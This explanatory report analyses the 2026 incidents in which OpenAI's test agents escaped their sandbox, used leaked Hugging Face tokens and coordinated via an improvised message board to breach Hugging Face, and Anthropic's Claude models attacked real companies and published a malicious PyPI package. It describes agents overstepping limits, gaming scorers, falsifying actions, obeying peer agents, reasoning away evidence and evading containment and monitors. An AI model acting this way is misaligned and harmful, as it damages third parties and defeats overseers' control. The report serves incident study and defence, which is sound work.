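In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Among other things, they used access tokens that Hugging Face users had leaked in public. OpenAI was the developer and operator, and Hugging Face was the service provider and main victim. Unlike PocketOS, which lost its own data through its own token, the users who exposed these tokens did not run the agents and were not the main victims.

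The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag hacking exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data (the "flag") from a target machine. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public, played a smaller part.

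### Where the agents found credentials

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report that describes four main finds of exposed credentials, two of them well before the attack.

| Date | Exposed credentials | How the agents reached the internet | What they did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | One Hugging Face user token | OpenAI's controlled web service | Looked for a file missing from a task |
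| 26 May | Six Hugging Face user tokens | OpenAI's controlled web service | Created a repository and a program that relayed web requests |
| 9 July | A user's credential for "Organization 1", a service OpenAI does not name | A flaw in Artifactory | Stored files, more credentials and attack programs |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face user tokens | A flaw in Artifactory | Shared them with other agents, who used them in the attack |

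In the simplest case, on May 13, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not find in public sources. OpenAI had given this experiment web access, so the agent did not have to escape a sandbox to get online. It reasoned that the file might have come from Hugging Face and used a stranger's token to look for it there. OpenAI does not report where the agent found the token or whether the search succeeded. Without the exposed token, the agent could not have searched that way, and if it had reported the missing file instead, the exposure would have had no effect that day.

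OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May episode was connected to the July attack on Hugging Face, and the agents involved in May were doing unrelated work. Still, OpenAI's agents had used strangers' tokens on two occasions more than six weeks before the attack.

The Organization 1 credential was in a public archive of pasted text. Agents started uploading material to the user's account within 45 minutes of finding the credential and kept using the account until 13 July. OpenAI found no sign of damage to Organization 1's systems or data beyond the use of that account.

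The 14 tokens were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. An agent confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens to a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post accompanying the technical report, adds that the agent "reconstructed" the tokens, so they may not have been in usable form when it found them. The number is also uncertain, because Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agent found two working credentials. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

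### What the exposure explains

The tokens let the agents upload data to Hugging Face from existing accounts. Agents had also tried to register their own accounts, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any succeed, so the tokens probably gave the agents access they otherwise lacked. The tokens' scope also mattered, because read-only tokens would not have allowed uploads.

An ordinary user's token does not give access to Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents got in by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. According to OpenAI, the attack affected 41 data-processing workers, and the agents downloaded four private code repositories. By then the agents were using credentials they had extracted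 through their attack, which worked for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system.

The exposure therefore explains how the agents were able to act as Hugging Face users, but not how they reached the company's servers. No single leaked token was decisive. If any of the 14 would have worked, each exposure scores 1/14 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, or 1/2 if only two tokens worked. Invalidating all of them might have stopped the agents, but the agents had already spent days trying different routes and might only have looked for other tokens.

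Hugging Face was better placed than most to find these tokens because they were on its own site. After an earlier breach, the company said it was expanding its ability to identify leaked tokens and "proactively invalidate them", according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. The tokens still worked on 10 July. If the agent had to assemble them from fragments, an automatic search for complete tokens could easily have missed them.

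### Containment and missed warnings

The July attack also required OpenAI's containment to fail. The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory that its maker, JFrog, did not know about and so had not patched. But OpenAI had several warnings that agents were misusing the service.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents knocked Artifactory offline, and investigators discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7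 July. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate by running the monitor on past records after improving it with knowledge of the incident, so the estimate may overstate what the earlier version would have caught.

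OpenAI learned of its role by finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, while it was investigating another alert. It asked Hugging Face to replace them, but Hugging Face had already replaced two in response to the break-in on its systems, a detail Willison (2026) highlights as a favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and the incident prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations.

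### Separate lessons for security and alignment

OpenAI divides the lessons in its technical report between security and alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. In the security lessons, OpenAI treats the agents much like any capable intruder. It warns that agents can persist, share discoveries and combine small weaknesses, so companies need several independent controls. It calls least privilege, the principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, "as vital as ever".

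OpenAI writes about understanding "the root cause" in the alignment lessons, which concern why the models acted beyond their task. It discusses the models' persistence, their unauthorised communication, and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in an unintended way. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits more often as one of the research model's training runs went on.

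The test made the incident worse. ExploitGym included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. An operator could have reduced both pressures by removing broken tasks and letting agents stop when they were stuck.

OpenAI also built a new evaluation on ExploitGym to test how much the agents' instructions and surrounding software mattered. Adding the standing instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The experiments were preliminary and did not recreate the whole incident, but they suggest that the setup OpenAI chose for the original evaluation was a cause of the incident, along with the models' training.

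OpenAI does not fault the users who leaked the tokens anywhere in the technical report. Its action plan covers its own networks, monitoring, training and incident response, and does not ask users to take better care of their credentials. In the blog post, OpenAI says it plans to train models to stay within their task and permissions even after discovering "exposed credentials". This plan assumes that credentials will be exposed, whereas the older convention assumed that there would be attackers.

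The users may have been careless even though OpenAI did not criticise them. OpenAI published nothing about who had leaked each token or how, and it would have been awkward for the company to criticise the owners when its agents had just used their tokens.

### Agents that knew and joined

The agents' reasoning during the attack is better evidence of choice than the PocketOS agent's apology, which it wrote afterwards. One agent described the group as attacking a third party "using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". It called this "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then added "Yet goal solution". The passage OpenAI published has gaps, but it shows the agent recognized that the token was leaked and that the task might not cover its use.

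If a model can count as a responsible agent, this choice is a fairly strong candidate for breaking the causal chain between the token's owner and the attack under Hart and Honoré's rule. It is a much weaker candidate for breaking the chain between the attack and OpenAI, which set the task and trained the model, as with the engineer in the clinic case.

Most agents that encountered the plan went along with it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then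 reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. Wijk and colleagues describe one that judged another agent's activity malicious and stayed out entirely. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering. OpenAI quotes similar refusals, including one from an agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." Neither source counted how many agents declined, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

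These refusals show that finding a leaked token did not automatically lead an agent to use it. They did little to protect Hugging Face, though, because hundreds of other agents could read the same message board. Any one agent's decision explains very little, so an investigator who wants to prevent a repeat has to look at how often a model chooses to use a leaked token, and at what in its training and instructions changes that rate.

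Pressure from other agents also played a part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its user had asked only for an attack on the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it. The error was partly about who could give permission, and OpenAI plans to address it by training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

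None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. In their paraphrase, one agent wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided that this was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone but did not look for one.

This evidence has weaknesses. The three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 7% of the transcripts also contain actions that the agents in them falsified while testing ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. The agents in the transcripts seemed uninterested in falsifying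 their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it, so their reasoning is more believable than the record of some of their commands.

### How the accounts differ

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company attributed the intrusion "end to end" to an autonomous agent system that had uploaded a malicious dataset and stolen internal credentials.

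On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own and wrote that they had used "stolen credentials" and unknown software flaws. In an update a week later, it reported that agents had used "publicly exposed" credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident. "Stolen" may have referred to credentials that agents took from Hugging Face's servers, so OpenAI did not necessarily change its story. But calling a credential "publicly exposed" rather than "stolen" shifts attention from the agent that took it to the person who left it in the open. Both descriptions are arguably accurate for the 14 tokens.

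On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details from OpenAI, and quoted a question about the agents' motives: "How did it rationalize its behavior?" ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence.

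Hugging Face released its postmortem around 28 July. Fortune (2026) reported that it was 23 pages long and that OpenAI had contributed to it. Willison (2026) called it "extremely detailed" and thought it could also serve as a crash course in modern security. In the postmortem, Hugging Face explains that the agents got in through two flaws in its own data-processing software, a starting point one would expect from a company explaining what it had to repair. It also reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of challenge solutions in five datasets.

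The accounts disagree most about motive. In July OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and wrote that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags. They had inferred from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they obtained each one. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators did not check its classifications closely.

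In its August blog post, OpenAI partly agrees, and adds that its version of the scorer made no such check. The agents therefore gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face, even as a way to cheat. A company that thinks its models were after answers might try to prevent another attack just by hiding the answers better. That would not be enough if the models were trying to satisfy a scorer they had imagined. The company would then also have to examine how training had taught them to reason about being scored.

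OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post that month it wrote that they "should have". Both wordings describe a missed opportunity to prevent the harm, but with "should have" OpenAI also accepts that it ought to have responded earlier.

### Limits on the independent investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out both occasions in May when agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens. The investigators also could not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards, or its handling of the incident.

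The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. Wijk and colleagues answered that it did contribute, because agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. The message board supports this answer well, but the answer concerns a condition of the test and does not explain why these models responded by breaking into another company.

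The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 selected transcripts and ended with about 1,300, which they believe contain the vast majority of the relevant activity. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, and they paraphrased others. They state that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

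One objection to the investigation is that OpenAI, its subject, also controlled its dates, questions, access and part of its wording. The investigators also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these concerns affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked.

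That reply is reasonably convincing for the questions they were allowed to answer, especially since they published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but it does not make up for the limits on what they could ask. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so their work does not confirm its account of the May tokens, the missed warnings or the training.

### METR's questions about motive and training

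On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a post on how outsiders could investigate agents' propensities (their tendencies to act in certain ways) after an incident. Six of the seven questions in the August investigation closely resemble questions in that post. The investigation did not cover three other questions METR had proposed: whether the conduct was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the conduct arose in training and could be corrected.

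For the tokens found on 10 July, this approach would start with what the agents were trying to get. The search for credentials seems to have begun when an agent trying to get a dataset open only to approved users asked on the message board whether anyone had a Hugging Face credential. An investigator would then ask why the agents put getting the dataset ahead of staying within the task, and which parts of training had rewarded that priority. The same questions would apply to the token used on 13 May, when the agent was allowed to be on the internet and no one was urging it on through a message board.

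A security investigation would also need to establish who leaked the tokens, why Hugging Face still accepted them and why the sandbox failed, which METR's questions do not cover. Answering METR's questions requires the developer's cooperation, because only OpenAI has the research model's full training history. OpenAI found that cheating and probing increased during training, but that does not prove the increase caused the July attack. OpenAI writes only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed".

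A stronger test would compare versions of the model from before and after the suspect training, or re-run the model from the moment it found the tokens. Anthropic had done both with recorded sessions of Claude Mythos Preview. Wijk and colleagues could not do either with OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to it.

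## Anthropic's first verdict and its revision (July to September 2026)

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, where it found that its Claude models had also broken into real companies. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic attributed this mainly to how the tests had been set up. It still had the models, so it ran experiments on them, and on 9 September it judged that they had been misaligned as well.

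### The break-ins and the credentials

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed. The prompts did not limit where a model could look for the flag. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards it puts around its released models, as is usual in such tests.

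Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing for about 1,800 actions, it found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that company instead. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four runs attacked the same company.

The exercise shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. Among other things, it read credentials from an exposed debug page, which programmers use to trace faults. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

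Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise's files that the fictional company's staff installed a particular Python package. No package with that name existed on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, so the model published a malicious one there. It first needed an email address to register an account, and it took hundreds of actions looking for a phone number, and briefly for money to pay for one, before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database.

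In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a stranger's machine. The table lists the most important credentials.

| Model | Where it got the credential | What it did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Inside the exercise | Reached the real internet |
| Mythos 5 | From the scanner that ran its malicious package | Entered a security company's live database |
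| Internal research model | On an exposed debug page | Helped itself into a company's application |
| Early Opus 4.6 | In a file on a machine it had already entered | Became the machine's administrator |

The older convention applies most simply to the debug page. Its owner left credentials where anyone online could read them, and an ordinary thief could have used them as easily as the model did.

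The scanner's credentials were exposed in a different sense, because they leaked only when the model's own code ran on the scanner. The security company contributed to the leak. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, and the principle of least privilege suggests that a machine for running suspicious code should not hold a credential for a live database. But the leak was part of the model's attack, and naming "leaked scanner credentials" as the root cause would record it as the victim's mistake. These credentials belong with those that an agent extracts by attack, although the model did not choose this company and did not know it existed when it published the package.

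### The verdict of 30 July

Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic's main reason was that its own prompt, which told the models to attack, also falsely told them that they were offline. Test environments often include realistic details, so it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

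Anthropic also noted that the Claude models had reached the internet by an open path, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw. It saw no sign that any model had a goal of its own beyond capturing the flag. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting, and Anthropic cautiously interpreted this as part of a pattern in which more advanced models behave better.

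Based on this diagnosis, Anthropic proposed that it and its suppliers check every route to the internet before a test, watch the logs during the test and review more of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic also thought the models would probably not have gone online at all if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope.

Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed, but that "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture" it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was generous to Irregular, which had built the environments. But Anthropic had also extended to its models the good faith that blameless postmortems assume of employees. Assuming good faith of a model amounts to a claim about what the model believed, which Anthropic had not yet tested.

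The July report already contained evidence against the first verdict. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned away this concern, partly because the systems it could see gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic conceded that, whatever Mythos 5 had believed, the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour. Anthropic had reached its verdict only a week after starting its review on 23 July.

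Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced a deeper analysis. It also described changes the company had already made, including monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic was therefore fixing the containment before it knew why the models had acted as they did. This was sensible, because the monitors would help under either diagnosis.

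### The verdict of 9 September

Anthropic revised its verdict in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), attributing the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. It defined biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that tend to justify one's actions, and recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. It had seen milder forms of both in earlier models, so it considered these incidents more severe but not a new kind of failure. It still found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence.

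Anthropic also wrote that, in retrospect, it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and it blamed the haste of the first report. One of its automated monitors made much the same error. When Anthropic ran that monitor on the Mythos 5 session, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it treated everything as simulated on the basis of the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

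The fourth incident happened in January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the session, and between attempts it got into a third party's machine, found the password file and read one person's private information. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other incident of similar severity.

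Anthropic studied this incident less closely than the others and was less worried by it, largely because the model had tried to give up. The incident also supports part of the July verdict, since the model would presumably have stopped before it touched anybody's machine if the command had worked.

### Fresh copies and the same evidence

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question.

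The research model showed a smaller gap. Fresh copies classified 66% of the evidence the original had gathered while debating whether it was in a simulation as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% for the original. When Anthropic replayed that debate, the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays, so its error was not due to chance.

Mythos 5 was probably less biased than the gap between 79% and 1% suggests. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original commented only when the subject came up. The original had also read Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access, which gave it good reason to doubt signs of a real network. The copies saw each output without that context. Still, in a session of almost 1,900 actions, the model never systematically tried to find out whether it was online.

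Anthropic also paused the recorded session at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, at about action 70, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. An impartial reader would have become more convinced that the actions might affect real systems, since signs of a real network kept accumulating.

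Mythos 5's answers also varied with the wording and setting of the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described its reply as a private note that the operators would not read. When it conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%. Anthropic infers from the contradictions that at least some of these answers cannot be honest reports of a belief. The contradictions could also mean that the model had no settled belief.

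### Editing the record and running it again

Anthropic re-ran each model from chosen points in its session, with another Claude model imitating the responses of the outside systems. This resampling depends much less than questioning does on what a model writes about itself, because the researchers can change the evidence and watch what the model does. The next table gives the main results.

| Model and starting point | Change to the record | What happened |
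|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | None | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of re-runs |
| | Signs of a real system, such as genuine certificates | Still about 45% |
| | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated way to upload |
| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | None | Acted against the company in 69% |
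| | A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| | A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | A note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model, at the point where it had stopped | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | 0% |
| | A thought, written in for it, that the company was real | 100% |

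The results for Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence against the July verdict. The signs of a real system raised the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it proceeded about as often as before. If it had proceeded because it believed the target was simulated, this much doubt should have held it back. In one re-run it wrote that the site looked like the real package index, or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless". A flat statement that the host was real did stop the original plan, so the model seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop.

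Permission was the deciding factor for Opus 4.7. The model already recognised that the company was real, and a further sign of this made no difference. When Anthropic questioned it, it answered 89% of the time that the company was a real operating business and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system, apparently on the assumption that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it acknowledged every time that nobody had. It could therefore have reached the right answer by asking itself who had authorised it, but in re-runs it raised the subject only 1.5% of the time. The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 re-runs in each condition, which is enough to separate 69% from 23% but too few to detect small differences.

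The research model's restraint had been one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July, but in the re-runs it stopped so rarely that the original decision looks like luck. Anthropic does not know whether the model would have stopped eventually, given many chances to do so. Anthropic also re-ran the session after giving the model a command for ending a broken task and promising no penalty for using it. The model then gave up within four turns every time it discovered that its target was down. When the re-runs began later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them.

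Another experiment bears on the simple fix Anthropic had suggested in July, a prompt that states what is in scope. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two models. A rule at the start of a session lasting more than ten hours might therefore lose its effect, although it might also have kept the model from adopting the plan at all. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the reminder came only after the plan was under way.

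Every re-run begins with the earlier part of a session in which the model was already misbehaving, so some of the later misbehaviour may be imitation. The language models that graded the results can also be wrong. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, which is a reason to give more weight to the drop from 69% to 23% than to either number alone.

Anthropic added the signs of a real system at actions 58 and 67, long before the security company's scanner leaked anything. The results help explain why Mythos 5 went ahead with its package. A larger gap for a report about credentials is that Anthropic describes no experiment that varied what the model knew about whose credentials it had received, or that added a warning against using them. The transcript shows that the model took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise, but the evidence for this is again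 mostly what the model wrote.

### Rebuilding the exercises

Seven runs of four models are too few to show a tendency, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran other models through them from the start. In the main simulation, a model faced a faulty capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. The researchers counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. A second scenario used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the limits of its sandbox. A third imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face, including stealing a service token and using it to read a private dataset.

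| Simulated scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the faulty exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on the imitation Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5. But Opus 4.7, one of the older models, took severely harmful actions in only 22% of runs of the faulty exercise, fewer than either of the newer ones. That fits poorly with the July suggestion that more advanced models respond more appropriately. Anthropic warns against ranking its models closely on these figures, because the results depend on the details of the AI system that simulates the environment. Because that system tries to provoke bad behaviour, the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

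A harder problem is that these environments really were simulations. In every run in which Mythos 5 did serious harm, it treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of those runs it thought the whole environment was simulated, and in the rest it thought the infrastructure was real but the people it met were bots or actors. Each time, it was right at least that there was a simulation. The replication therefore shows how readily a model causes harm once it has decided that its situation is fake, but it is weaker evidence of how often a model would decide that wrongly.

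The imitation of Hugging Face produced the clearest sign that training affects how an agent treats a token. No production model attacked the imitation, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked it in 38% of runs. The exercise and the simulated weaknesses were the same for every model, so the difference has to come from the models.

### The search through training

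Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the models' biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. "Root cause" here means the cause of a trait in the models, while earlier investigators had used it for the cause of an event, so this result does not mean that the incidents had no root cause.

Much of the training consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in a few per cent of the training attempts. Most often the model recognised that it was breaking a rule and went ahead because the tests would not check for it. In Mythos 5, mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of attempts to 2.0% as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not teaching it directly.

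The behavior closest to the incident was rarer. In about 0.025% of its training attempts, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest on an imitation website and justified it by saying the site was fake. Some of these tasks were faulty and had no proper solution, and the model responded by guessing passwords, resetting other people's accounts, getting around logins and, once, paying with a colleague's card. The model was right that these sites were simulated. Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulated settings biases its models towards thinking they are in one. It has since corrected or removed many of the tasks.

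Anthropic's staff had prepared a few training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and a second version without them, adding a penalty for unnecessary questions to the second. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

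A later comparison supports this. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy's median score was 2 and the released model's was 4. This doesn't prove that the other version would have left PyPI alone, but on Lewis's account of causation, the decision would still count as a cause if it made the upload much more likely. NASA's analysts would also stop at this sort of cause, because it lies in how an organisation weighed usefulness against caution, which the organisation can change.

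### Misalignment or mistake

Researchers have begun to call this kind of inquiry "model forensics". *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, defines it as finding out why a model took a concerning action. The post classes a bad action as misalignment if the model knew the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it. The distinction affects the fix, because a simple filter on dangerous commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model that is subverting its overseers on purpose will find a way around the filter.

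The post also warns that "behavior underdetermines motivation", meaning that several motives can fit the same conduct. It collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled their shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. They had been confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and they stopped disabling the mechanism when researchers told them that the shutdown did.

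The recommended method is to work out what each possible motive predicts and then test the predictions. In the post's example, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to commit a small code change. Existing errors blocked the commit, and in 13% of runs the model disobeyed its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding work, it should have cheated less when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it knew that the developer would disapprove, it should have tried to avoid a thorough review of its work, but it showed no such tendency. The investigators therefore found laziness but no substantial evidence of misalignment. They cautioned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested or misunderstood the choice of review.

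This sort of test gives a fairly clear result for Opus 4.7. Its attacks dropped sharply when a banner forbade access, but the banner would have given it no new information if it had already known that it was exceeding its permission. On the forensic definition, its attack was mostly a mistake about authority, though a careless one. The research model's actions also look more like a mistake than a knowing violation. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion partly because that conclusion let it continue, and took a legitimate way out when Anthropic offered one early enough.

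Mythos 5 is harder to classify. If it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, strong doubt should have reduced the harmful actions, but it didn't. If it was indifferent to real harm, a flat statement that the setting was real should have made no difference, but it did. A strong drive to finish the task, which gives way only to certainty or a very recent order, fits both results. So does difficulty with long sessions, in which the model loses track of what it read a few turns ago, which would be a fault of capability more than of motive.

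Anthropic also wanted evidence that didn't depend on the model's own account, so it used a tool that turns internal activity into sentences, as it had with Mythos Preview. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output gave some indication that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

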